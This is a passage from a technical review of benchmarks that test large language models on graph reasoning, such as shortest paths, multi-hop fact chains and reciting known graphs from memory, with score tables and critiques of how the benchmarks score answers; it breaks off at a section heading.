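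### Wrong answers on samples of real networks

GraphArena, the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, takes its graphs from real networks. For shortest distance, it uses part of DBpedia with over a million entities and seven million relations. To sample each graph, a program walks randomly from a starting node, occasionally returning to it, and keeps the nodes it visits most. There are 500 small graphs of 4 to 19 nodes and 500 large ones of 20 to 50. The edges have no direction or weight. The model has to write out the path itself.

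An answer is correct if the path is a shortest one, suboptimal if it is valid but too long, hallucinated if the format is right but the path is not valid, and missing if the program cannot extract a path. The published rates for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, work out as follows (in percent):

| Graphs | Correct | Suboptimal | Hallucinated | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90.2 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
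| Large | 72.0 | 6.8 | 19.2 | 2.0 |

GPT-4o's wrong paths were usually invalid. On the large graphs, it gave nearly three times as many invalid paths as valid ones that were too long. A model that reads the graph correctly but searches badly would give more overlong paths than invalid ones.

Tang and colleagues tested ten models on shortest distance and three other graph tasks, and averaged the results across the four tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave hallucinated answers to 13.4% of the small problems and 29.5% of the large ones. The rates were 27.3% and 49.0% for Llama 3 70B, and 53.9% and 78.2% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Graph problems separated the two Llama models better than GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. The gap in accuracy between them was 33 points on small graphs and 13 points on GSM8K.

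Random graphs were easier than real ones. In a separate comparison on shortest distance, GPT-4o hallucinated answers for 7.8% of the small real graphs and 2.0% of random graphs of similar size. For the large graphs, the rates were 22.4% and 14.6%. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the irregular structure of real networks and warn that testing only on random graphs could overestimate a model's ability.

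### Training on one kind of problem and testing on another

In one response to these failures, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 additional GraphArena problems with their solutions. Its average accuracy on the four easier kinds of task rose from 20% to 84% on small graphs and from 10% to 42% on large ones. The gain could come from learning to search or from learning what solutions to these problems usually look like.

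Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*, designed a test called NLGift to distinguish the two. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on 500 problems of one kind and tested them on 500 of another. The difference between the two kinds could be in the wording, the edge weights, the structure of the graph or the type of problem. To measure how much of the training carried over, they used

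gain recovered = (A − U) / (M − U),

where all three scores come from the new kind of problem. A is the score after training on the old kind, U the score with no training, and M the score after training on the new kind itself. A value of 1 means that training on the old kind helped just as much. Comparing with M matters because a new kind of problem may simply be harder, and then M will be low as well. Zhang and colleagues call the result a strong recovery if the value is at least 0.8.

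Here are GPT-3.5's scores on shortest paths, in percent, with the gain recovered worked out from them:

| Trained on → tested on | U | A | M | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1–10 → weights 11–100 | 41.4 | 63.8 | 62.8 | 1.05 |
| One random graph generator → another | 38.4 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 0.94 |
| "Alice and Carol are friends" → "node 1 is connected to node 3" | 23.4 | 42.6 | 54.2 | 0.62 |
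| 3–10 nodes → 11–25 nodes | 32.6 | 49.2 | 65.0 | 0.51 |
| Whether a path exists → shortest path | 42.0 | 51.2 | 62.0 | 0.46 |
| Ordering tasks by prerequisites → shortest path | 42.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | −0.20 |

The benefits of training held when the weights or the method of generating the graphs changed, but carried over only in part to larger graphs or new wording. Training on a different type of problem sometimes made results worse. Across both models, there were 24 combinations of training on one of the four problem types and testing on another. None reached a strong recovery, and only 8 gave a statistically significant gain over no training.

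Llama 2 depended more on wording. After training on shortest paths among friends, it scored 24.2% on problems about friends. On the same kind of graph with numbered nodes, it scored 2.8%, hardly better than the 1.6% it scored without that training. A model that had learned to follow edges should score about the same whether the nodes are people or numbers.

GPT-3.5 scored 85.4% on small graphs after training on large ones, compared with 83.4% after training on small ones. Training on small graphs, however, was poor preparation for large ones.

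Zhang and colleagues also tested both models on tasks that involve a graph only implicitly, such as combining several facts to answer a question or planning steps that depend on one another. Training on graph problems significantly improved results in 6% of cases and worsened them in 69%.

These failures are good evidence that the models relied on patterns from their training problems. For example, the score M shows that GPT-3.5 could learn the larger graphs, so their difficulty alone doesn't explain why training on small ones helped so much less. However, the scoring requires both the reasoning and the answer to match, so a model trained on one type of problem could lose points on another for setting out its steps differently. The researchers added format instructions to reduce this. The training sets were also small, at 500 examples, and longer and more varied training, which NLGift did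 not test, might teach a more general method.

### What a good score on a small graph proves

A model can solve many small problems without searching, so success is harder to interpret than failure. In a sample problem from Tang and colleagues, the model must find the shortest path from Texas to the United States in a graph of five nodes and five facts. One fact connects them directly, so the model only has to find a line that contains both names. Even when the shortest path has more steps, there may be so few possible routes that a model can find it by listing some of them.

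By 2025 the GraphArena graphs had become too easy to compare the best models on shortest distance. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports these accuracies for small and large graphs:

| Model | Small graphs | Large graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 58.0 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8 | 94.2 |

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from a Chinese laboratory, was nearly perfect at finding shortest paths, so the test cannot rank the much stronger models of 2026. The model did far worse at finding a graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest distances between pairs of nodes. It scored 85.0% on small graphs and 44.8% on large ones, which had at most 30 nodes. Some drop is to be expected because a graph of 30 nodes has 435 pairs, but the result also shows that a model can be excellent at finding one path and still be unable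 to survey a whole small graph reliably.

NLGraph, CogEval and NLGift all tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show whether current models still count mentions or do worse when the wording changes. Small graphs can still be difficult for recent models that have to answer without writing out any steps. Detkov and colleagues reported low two-hop scores under that condition in 2026.

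## Paths through a knowledge graph of countries

NLGraph and most of the tests that followed it used numbered nodes. In KG-LLM-Bench, which Markowitz and colleagues published in April 2025, a model is given 200 real facts about countries and has to find the shortest path between two of the items in them. On average, seven models from 2024 correctly judged whether a single fact was in the graph 86% of the time, but they gave an accepted shortest path only 7.5% of the time.

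### The graph and the questions

The facts come from WikiDataSets Countries, a subset of Wikidata. According to *GraphSeek* (2026), which reuses the dataset, it includes every item Wikidata classes as a country or a kind of country, such as a historical country, along with facts that link those countries to other things, such as their currencies. The version in KG-LLM-Bench has 3,552 countries and 27,226 other items. About 11,000 facts connect two countries, through relations such as "borders" and "followed by", and about 52,000 connect a country to something else, such as a language. The classes are loose, and one sample prompt labels Andhra Pradesh, an Indian state, as a country.

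To write a question, a program picks ten items and makes two of them the start and the target. It finds all the shortest paths between those two in the full graph and adds the items on one of these paths to the original ten. Then it collects the facts immediately around every item it has picked and deletes facts at random until 200 remain. It never deletes a fact on the chosen path, so every question has an answer.

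A path can follow a fact in either direction, so two countries that belong to the same organisation are at most two hops apart. Markowitz and colleagues point out that this may make the task harder, because the model has to use some facts in the opposite direction from how they are written.

Each question comes in five formats. The simplest is a list of edges, one fact per line, such as "(Brunei, member of, World Trade Organization)". Two others, YAML and JSON, name each subject once and group its facts underneath. RDF Turtle and JSON-LD are web standards that give every item a code and state its name separately. In Turtle, Brunei's membership becomes a link labelled R2 from item 3 to item 301, and other lines give the names for R2, 3 and 301.

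Two of the sample prompts appear to have their format descriptions swapped, with the list of edges described as JSON and the JSON as a list of edges. If the real prompts had the same mistake, it did little harm to the models' ability to read the facts. They scored 93% and 91% on single facts in these two formats, higher than in the other three.

### Scores for single facts and for paths

Each model answered 100 shortest-path questions in each of the five formats, 500 in total. It then answered them all again with invented names in place of the real ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

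| Model | Single facts | Shortest path, real names | Shortest path, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94.2 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| Nova Pro | 93.4 | 27.0 | 25.4 |
| Nova Lite | 90.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.6 | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 86.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

The gap between the first two columns is partly due to the kind of question. Half of the single-fact questions have the answer "yes", so a model that guesses scores 50%, which is about what the tiny Llama 3.2 1B managed. Guessing almost never works on a path question, because the model has to write out the right names in the right order. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. Gemini 1.5 Flash got all 100 single-fact questions right when the facts came as a list of edges, but only 8 of the 100 path questions.

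The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks suspicious. The model had the best score on single facts and on finding the most connected node in the graph, and was one of the two best models overall. A model this capable should find at least a few short paths by luck, but it scored zero in 1,000 attempts.

### What the strict scoring hid

KG-LLM-Bench scores by exact match, so a correct path in the wrong format scores zero. Some models ignored the formatting instructions and wrote out long reasoning. Markowitz and colleagues scored the answers again under a more flexible rule. Scores did not change for the models that had followed the format, but they rose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Under the flexible rule, Llama did very well with RDF Turtle and JSON-LD, where its exact-match scores had been 1% and 0%. Its low score in the table therefore mostly reflects a failure to follow the required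 format, and the 7.5% average understates how often the models found a path.

Besides giving paths in the wrong format, Claude answered a large proportion of the questions by saying that no path exists, which is always wrong here. This proportion also includes empty answers and refusals. Reporting no path is the opposite of hallucination, because the model has not invented an edge. Claude's score of zero therefore combines correct paths in the wrong format, false "no path" answers and wrong paths, so it shows very little about how often Claude made up connections.

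Claude could have given some of the "no path" answers because it followed facts only from subject to object. Searching that way finds no path between two countries whose only link is an organisation they both belong to. That answer would be correct under the strict rule for directed graphs, but KG-LLM-Bench allows facts to be followed in either direction. Scoring these answers against both rules would show whether Claude had searched badly or had read the question differently.

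### Paths that are too short

Accuracy fell as the true distance grew to four, and only one question had a distance of five, too few to extend the trend. Most of the paths the models gave were shorter than the true distance and so contained at least one invented edge.

This test gives stronger evidence of invention than most. The program measures distances in the full graph, so any path shorter than the measured distance must use at least one edge that is missing from all 63,000 facts, not just from the 200 in the prompt. The edge could still be true, because Wikidata is incomplete. But the model is instructed to use only the facts in the prompt, and none of them supports the edge.

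If a model leaves the start or the target out of its list of names, a program that counts the names will undercount the path's length by one hop, even if every edge is real. Checking each pair of names against the graph would avoid this.

A common wrong answer was a direct link from start to target. Often the two were countries that share a property, and the model had left out the shared item between them. This is a milder error than linking two countries that have nothing in common, because the model found the right connection but reported it wrongly.

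### Whether misread facts explain the low scores

Misread facts add up over a path, and estimating their effect requires correcting the single-fact score for guessing. If a model knows a share q of the answers and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right, it scores q + (1 − q)/2, so q is twice the score minus one. A score of 99% gives a q of 0.98, and the chance of reading three facts in a row correctly is then 0.98³, or about 94%.

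Amazon's Nova Pro was the only model to score above 25% on path questions, and its results differed sharply between formats. The table compares its actual scores with this estimate for three hops, in percent, and gives the average prompt length in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

| Format | Tokens | Single facts | Estimate for three hops | Shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of edges | 2,645 | 99 | 94 | 15 |
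| YAML | 2,903 | 93 | 64 | 11 |
| JSON | 4,505 | 97 | 83 | 17 |
| RDF Turtle | 8,171 | 88 | 44 | 50 |
| JSON-LD | 13,503 | 90 | 51 | 42 |

The questions mix several distances, so the estimates are rough. With the two web standards, Nova Pro's scores are close to what misreading alone would produce. With the three simpler formats, its scores are far below that level, although the model read single facts better in all three.

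Searching for a path takes more look-ups than following a known one, which could lower the scores further. But something other than misreading lowered Nova Pro's scores in the simpler formats. Its 15% with the list of edges would correspond to about 94 look-ups at 98% accuracy each, which is possible if it checked half the list. However, it misread facts more often in RDF Turtle, so the same search there should have failed nearly every time, and it answered half of the questions correctly.

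Another task in the benchmark suggests that collecting all of a node's neighbours is also hard. When asked how many relations of a given type a country has, the models were right over 80% of the time if the answer was one, and at least half the time if it was two to four. For larger answers, accuracy dropped quickly to around 10%. A breadth-first search needs the complete list of neighbours at every step, so it would probably fail at well-connected countries. But this doesn't explain the differences between formats either, because Nova Pro counted better with the list of edges (46%) than with RDF Turtle (33%).

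Markowitz and colleagues suspect there is a more fundamental reason why the web standards work better for paths, but do not identify it. One possible reason is that these formats give every item its own entry, including organisations and languages. In the simpler formats, an organisation may appear only at the end of other items' facts. A model may be less likely to skip an item that has its own entry when writing out a path. Adding an entry for each item to the plain list of edges would test this.

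The advantage was also far from general. Averaged over all seven models, the web standards scored 10.6% on path questions, while the simpler formats scored between 5.3% and 5.7%. Without Nova Pro, every format scored between 3% and 6%. Across all five of the benchmark's tasks, JSON was the best format, and RDF Turtle and JSON-LD were the worst.

Newer models may depend less on format. Herbst and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 88% on graph problems in three of the four formats they tried, while smaller models varied more. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* tested six models from 2025 and 2026 on answering questions from Wikidata facts presented in seven formats. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formats differed by 0.234 on one-hop questions but only 0.036 on three-hop questions. The three-hop questions came from a different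 collection, which may explain the smaller difference. Neither study had models produce the kind of path that gave Nova Pro such uneven results.

### Invented names and the answer key

Replacing the real names with invented ones lowered the average path score from 7.5% to 5.5%, but the average over all five tasks barely changed, from 38.5% to 38.3%. Markowitz and colleagues explain that the random samples already prevent models from using what they remember. For example, knowing how many countries France borders doesn't help if the prompt contains only some of those borders.

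This explanation fits the counting tasks better than the path task. Correct answers on the path task fell by about a quarter, from 263 to 194 out of 3,500. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for more than half of the drop, going from 52 correct paths to 13. GPT-4o mini went from 72 to 51. Nova Pro barely changed, from 135 to 127, so memory of real countries does not explain its lead.

A model can score points from memory, because the answer key also accepts shortest paths that are in the full graph but not in the prompt. Suppose the prompt connects two countries through a shared neighbour, but the random deletions have removed the facts that both belong to the World Trade Organization. A model that answers with the route through the WTO still scores a point, though neither edge was in the prompt. It can guess this route without searching, because so many countries are members.

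Because the answer key also accepts every shortest path in the sample, correcting the flaw could only lower the model's scores or leave them unchanged, and the contrast with single facts would remain.

The version with invented names largely avoids this flaw, because an organisation missing from the sample has no invented name and the model cannot put it in a path. If the flaw caused the whole difference between the two versions, about a quarter of the correct answers with real names would be undeserved. That estimate is probably too high, because the model also has to copy the invented names exactly, and one wrong letter can turn a correct path into a wrong one. The single-fact questions don't help in judging this, because they don't require writing any names. Gemini scored 94.2% on them with both real and invented names. Checking the saved answers against the 200 facts in each prompt would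 show how many were undeserved, without running any model again.

### Newer models

No one appears to have rerun the shortest-path task on models from late 2025 or 2026, so the scores are for models from 2024. Three other benchmarks give partial evidence about newer models.

The *LLM KG Bench Leaderboard*, which is separate from the similarly named KG-LLM-Bench, tests whether models can read and write RDF, the family of formats that includes Turtle, and SPARQL, a language for querying such data. It includes five of the seven models from KG-LLM-Bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.93 out of 1, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.90) and GPT-5.4 (0.91), both from 2026. The better models of 2024 could already handle the notation, which is further evidence that their trouble with paths had another cause.

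Newer models do much better on problems that require reasoning about a whole graph. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelGraph*, an archived leaderboard with 200 questions, includes tasks such as finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. GPT-5.4 scores 84.5%, compared with 28% for Nova Pro, 23.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and 19% for Nova Lite. These graphs have numbered nodes, and the tasks are often harder than finding a path, so the scores are weak evidence about whether models invent connections between countries.

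The closest successor, *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026), takes its graphs from real citations between scientific papers, and a path can follow a citation in either direction. All the papers at the core of each graph date from April 2026 or later, so a model is unlikely to remember them. Unrelated text surrounds the citations, which brings the prompts to 200,000 tokens, about 75 times the length of KG-LLM-Bench's lists of edges.

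Eight models had to decide whether a path connects two papers, pick the one reachable paper out of several, and count all the reachable papers. Averaged over the three tasks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 83% and 87% for papers up to 15 hops apart, and 59% at 31 hops. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% at 7 hops to 54% at 31. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and the three Qwen3.5 models got none of the counting questions right.

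On yes-or-no questions, several models nearly always answered no at the longer distances. GPT-5.6 Luna answered no to 84 of 100 questions of mixed distance. It was right about every unconnected pair but only 32% of the connected ones. Dai and colleagues had found that GPT-4, by contrast, often made up a path between unconnected nodes.

Tran and Saparov then tested whether offering a negative answer was itself the cause. In the task of picking the reachable paper, they added the choice "none of these", which was never correct, and changed nothing else. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14%, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model's from 72% to 15%. Both chose the new option more than 80 times out of 100 and wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. The weaker models could often find the path when the choices implied that one existed, but stopped searching early when they could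 answer "none of these". Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have done the same in KG-LLM-Bench. However, GraphNIAH doesn't require the path itself, so a "yes" based on an invented citation counts the same as one based on a complete search.

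## Facts in the prompt compared with facts in memory

In KG-LLM-Bench, a model that remembered facts about real countries could score points for paths that weren't in the prompt. A cleaner design is to ask the same kind of question twice, once with the facts in the prompt under invented names and once with no facts in the prompt. *ImplicitHop*, which Detkov and colleagues published in October 2026, does this with chains of facts from Wikidata. A simpler part of it uses random graphs with meaningless labels. The researchers tested 15 open models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and switched off written reasoning so that each model had to answer immediately. Most of the published figures are for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

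### Nodes exactly k hops away

The random-graph questions are about shells. A shell is the set of nodes exactly k hops from a starting node a:

S_k(a) = {u in V : dist(a, u) = k}

V is the set of all nodes in the graph. Shells are the layers of a breadth-first search. For example, in the graph of invented countries, Arden's second shell is Eskova and Delphine.

There are four questions for each shell. For Arden's second shell they would be:

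- Verify: is Eskova exactly two hops from Arden? (Yes.)
- Count: how many nodes are exactly two hops from Arden? (Two.)
- Name one: name a node exactly two hops from Arden. (Eskova or Delphine.)
- List all: list every node exactly two hops from Arden. (Both.)

The word "exactly" turns these into questions about shortest paths. A node with a shorter route from the start belongs to an earlier shell, so the model has to find a route of k hops and rule out any shorter one.

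In these graphs, a model could answer most two-hop questions correctly without checking for shorter routes. The nodes have three neighbours on average, so the end of a two-hop route is also a direct neighbour of the start only about 6% of the time. A model that took any two steps without turning back and named the node it reached would be right about 94% of the time. At three hops, the same method would still be right about 72% of the time.

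### Scores on the random graphs

The three main models did far worse than that. The table gives their lowest and highest scores, in percent.

| Question | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one | 99–100 | 9–40 | 12–24 |
| List all | 71–100 | 12 or less | 12 or less |
| Count | 43–69 | 16 or less | 16 or less |

On the verify questions, scores fell from 93–100% at one hop to 49–56% at three hops, where random guessing would score about 50%. The other 12 models followed the same pattern, so size alone doesn't prevent the drop.

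Guessing can also produce correct answers to the naming question. A graph of 55 nodes has on average about eight nodes two hops from the start and 14 three hops from it, so a label picked at random would be right about 14% of the time at two hops and 25% at three. None of the three models beat that at three hops. Scores below the guessing level suggest that the models often named a node at the wrong distance, perhaps a direct neighbour, whose label is the easiest to find.

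In the one-hop column, every model listed a node's neighbours more reliably than it counted them, even though a correct list is enough to work out the count. A model writes a list one name at a time and can check each new name against those already written, but it has to produce a count in one go. Listing may therefore work partly as a small amount of written reasoning.

These scores measure whether a model can combine edges that it reads correctly one at a time. They don't count invented edges, because none of the questions asks for a route. A model that can't combine edges but has to give a route anyway will probably have to make up a step.

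### Chains of facts from Wikidata

For the second experiment, Detkov and colleagues took 30 relations that have only one answer, such as "director", "father" and "birth year", and built chains of one to six facts about popular subjects. There are 200 chains of each length. In one condition, the facts are in the prompt, but every person, film or company has an invented name. Sixteen decoy chains with the same relations are mixed in, so the model can't find the answer by looking for the only birth year in the text. In the other condition, the prompt contains no facts, so the model has to rely on memory.

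The memory condition uses only chains whose single facts the model knows, because otherwise a low score may reflect missing facts rather than a failure to grasp structure. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2023) measured recall of two-hop paths by taking the pairs of facts for which a model knew at least one and counting how often it knew both. GPT-4 scored 6.37%. Missing facts alone could explain this score, since a model that recalls each fact independently with probability r has an expected score of r/(2 − r), which is 6.4% when r is 12%.

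Shortcuts pose the opposite danger, since they let a model answer without combining any facts. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that a model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together in training, and could answer without working out the year. They excluded questions where the first item and the answer might have appeared together.

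Detkov and colleagues used a looser filter. They removed any chain in which two non-consecutive items are directly linked in Wikidata, or in which a later item's name appears inside an earlier one, as "Toronto" does in "University of Toronto". Two items without a Wikidata link can still appear together in ordinary text, so the memory scores may be somewhat too high.

### Following a chain in the prompt and from memory

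With two hops, every model was right 100% of the time when the facts were in the prompt and 37–64% of the time from memory. The models had every fact in those chains in memory, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the gap. With four or more hops, no model was right more than 12% of the time from memory.

The prompt scores stayed high for more hops and then fell steeply. All three models scored at least 94% up to three hops. Kimi went from 99% at three hops to 81%, 58% and 29% at four, five and six. Small errors adding up at a constant rate would not explain this drop, since 99% over three hops means about 99.7% per hop, which predicts 98% over six. Kimi seems instead to have run out of depth, the number of steps it can take internally before it has to answer.

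The six-hop comparison is weaker than the two-hop one. With 17 chains in the prompt, a model that picks the end of one at random is right about 6% of the time. DeepSeek and Nemotron were at that level by six hops, so their scores don't show whether the prompt still helped them. Only Kimi was clearly above both chance and the 2–6% that the models scored from memory.

The gap between prompt and memory may arise because a language model passes its input through a fixed series of layers, and a fact from training may be retrievable only in some of them. To say when the director of *Jaws* was born, the model has to retrieve the director and then, in a later layer, that person's birth year. If the birth year is retrievable only in layers before the one where the model retrieves the director, the model can't retrieve it in time. Facts in the prompt are less restricted because the model can access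 the text in any layer.

Combining facts in this way also seems to need a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models that answered single questions about birth years correctly 99.1–100% of the time. When the answer depended on an intermediate person, only the largest models, with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

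### Why following a chain is easier than searching a graph

The models were right about every two-hop chain in the prompt, but in the random graphs they named a node two hops away at most 40% of the time. The amount of text doesn't explain this difference. With 16 decoys, three-hop chains contain 51 facts and six-hop chains contain 102, while the random graphs have about 83 edges. The models did well with 51 facts, and even with 102, Kimi did better on six-hop chains than any of the three models did on three hops in a random graph.

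A chain question specifies the relation to look up at each step. In "the birth year of the director of *Jaws*", the relations are "director" and then "birth year", and each matches only one fact, so the number of look-ups equals the number of hops. In the random graph, a node has about three neighbours, the edges have no names, and one edge from each neighbour leads back to the previous node. Finding every node two hops away takes about four look-ups of a node's neighbours, and finding every node three hops away takes about 12. The model also has to discard nodes it has already found.

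That accounts for the listing and counting scores, but not fully for the naming scores, since taking any two steps forward would nearly always give a correct answer. Perhaps the models had trouble choosing among the three neighbours when nothing in the question favoured one. The experiment can't confirm this, but random graphs with named edges, and questions that specified which edge to take, would test it directly.

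Theory doesn't rule out that transformers, the networks behind language models, could search a graph without writing out steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a design in which each layer beyond the second doubles how far ahead the network can check whether a node is reachable before it makes a move. This implies that a few extra layers would be enough for three hops. But training may never produce such a design. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that small transformers trained on search problems failed on larger graphs. They still had difficulty as the graphs grew when they could write out a depth-first search, which follows one route to its end and then backs up.

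### What real names add

In a third condition, the prompt gave the facts under their real names, among 16 real decoy chains. At six hops, the models scored 36–71% in this condition, 4–29% with invented names, and 2–6% from memory.

The prompt and memory seem to help the model within a single attempt at the question. For example, a model that loses its place at the fourth fact may be able to supply that fact from memory and continue. Two separate attempts, one from the prompt with a 29% chance of success and one from memory with a 6% chance, would succeed at least once about 33% of the time. Even the lowest score with real names was higher than that, so separate attempts can't explain the whole gain.

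Real names also let a model get the right answer without following the chain. If the chain starts with a Japanese film, the ending is more likely to be a Japanese city than a Brazilian one. Clues like this could rule out most of the 17 possible endings, and a model that narrowed them to two would be right half the time by guessing. The real-name scores are therefore a poor measure of whether models follow the facts in the prompt, though they are a fair measure of how well models answer questions about familiar things.

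Remembered facts can also hurt a model's performance. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, put the same 161,000 Wikidata facts into two sets of documents, one with real names and one with invented names, such as Caleb Ardent for Geoffrey Hinton. They tested GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on questions that combine several facts. Without documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 with real names and almost nothing with invented ones. Given the right documents among a few irrelevant ones, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. The researchers' explanation is that the invented names kept remembered facts from distracting the models.

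Such distraction probably had little effect in *ImplicitHop*, because the facts it gives about real names are true and mostly match what the models learned in training. Attaching false facts to real names, such as giving *Jaws* a different director, would show how often models answer from memory instead of from the prompt.

### Stronger models that answer without writing steps

The memory scores apply to open models only. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, published in January 2026, tested closed models without a chain of thought ("no-CoT") on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so the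 test used a workaround, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised its scores.

The same work also found an advantage for facts in the prompt. When Claude Opus 4.5 had a table of possible answers for each step and saw the problem several times, it answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question also helped models answer from memory, raising Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at three hops from 18% to 34%. The numbers carry no information about the question, so accuracy is probably limited partly by how much computation a model can do before it answers.

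By September 2026 the limit had moved again. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* includes a question about a capital city's airport. The model has to identify the inventor the airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Other versions add steps at the start, so the model must first work out the city. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 20 or 50 attempts.

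| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The city of Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Adding one easy fact, where Einstein was born, cut Astra's score from 62% to 20%. This result comes from a single question in four versions, picked from 24 prompts because the results were instructive, so it is weak evidence about the average chain. Still, it shows that at least one model can follow longer chains from memory than the open models in *ImplicitHop* could. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also found a clear improvement on multi-hop look-ups.

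All of these results concern models that answer without writing out steps, but people rarely use models that way for hard questions. Once a model writes "the director is Steven Spielberg", a two-hop question becomes a one-hop question, which the model can nearly always answer. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most gains in capability since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. Written reasoning even improves the recall of single facts, although *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that invented facts in that reasoning make the final answer less likely to be right.

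### Reciting a whole graph from memory

A chain question shows one path through the graph a model remembers. Le Merrer and Tredan (2025), in *LLMs Hallucinate Graphs Too*, asked for the whole graph. They chose well-known graphs that are easy to find online and so were probably in the training data. One was Zachary's karate club, which has 78 edges and records friendships among 34 members of an American university club in the 1970s. They asked 21 models to list its edges.

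No model got it exactly right. These are some of the results:

| Model | Nodes | Edges | Distance from the true graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| True graph | 34 | 78 | 0 |
| DBRX | 34 | 80 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 71 | 3.74 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6 | 8 | 11.14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 | 57 | 12.37 |
| Mistral Large | 34 | 153 | 18.49 |
| Qwen2 72B | 34 | 64 | 22.18 |

The distance in the last column measures how much the two graphs differ in the number of edges at each node. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. DBRX added two edges that don't exist. If they touched four different nodes, each of those nodes had one edge too many, and the distance is the square root of four, which matches the 2.0 in the table.

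Le Merrer and Tredan note that a distance of zero would not prove that a graph is right. Six nodes in a ring and six nodes in two separate triangles both have two edges at every node, but in the second graph nine of the 15 node pairs are unconnected. The measure also ignores node names, because the models labelled nodes differently. It can rank Llama 2's six-node fragment above Qwen2's full-sized graph, which had nearly the right number of edges but arranged them as a star around two central nodes.

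For very small graphs the researchers used a stricter measure, edit distance, which is the smallest number of nodes and edges that must be added or deleted to turn one graph into the other. Suppose a model recited the graph of invented countries but left out the Coast League and joined Arden directly to Delphine. The edit distance would be four, counting two deleted edges, one deleted node and one added edge.

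One study gave ten models the numbers of five of the smallest graphs in a standard atlas of 1,252, asked for the graphs, and averaged the distances between the answers and the correct graphs. GPT-4o had the best average, 2.2, and Command R+ the worst, 38.0. Only GPT-4o got any graphs exactly right, a triangle and a four-node star. A triangle isn't hard to write down, so the errors came mostly from failing to match numbers to graphs. The ranking had a correlation of 0.3 with a much larger leaderboard of hallucination rates, which could easily be chance with ten models. Richardeau, Chali and colleagues (2024) call the correlation "rather weak" in *LLMs Prompted for Graphs*, an extended version of the study.

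A model can describe a graph correctly without reproducing all of it. In one answer, Llama 3.1 405B introduces the karate club as a network of 34 members, but the edges it then lists include only 30 of them.

A model can probably recall a graph better if the graph appeared more often in its training data. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), researchers asked a model for the edges of several published networks of causes and effects. It recalled the Asia network, a famous textbook example about lung disease, very well. For a network about the British property market, it gave 25 nodes, of which only two were correct, and no correct edges. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's version of Roget's Thesaurus shared only 8.8% of its nodes with the original.

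The wording of the request affects all of these counts. The prompt for the causal networks encouraged guessing, because it told the model to do its best even if it didn't believe it had memorised them. Le Merrer and Tredan dropped the few models that refused or said they had no access to the data, so their results leave out the models that invented nothing. Offering "I don't know this graph" as an answer, and counting how often models chose it, would separate edges that a model wrongly remembers from edges it makes up because the prompt requires a list.

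## Shortest distance with the graph shown, shuffled or removed

In *ImplicitHop*, a model either read the facts in the prompt or had to remember them. HopQA, a test that Guo and colleagues published in August 2026, also questions models with and without the graph, but it supplies the graph as lists of numbers instead of text. It has 1,000 test questions for each graph, with answers balanced across 1 to 5, so guessing scores 20%.

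### A graph as a row of vectors

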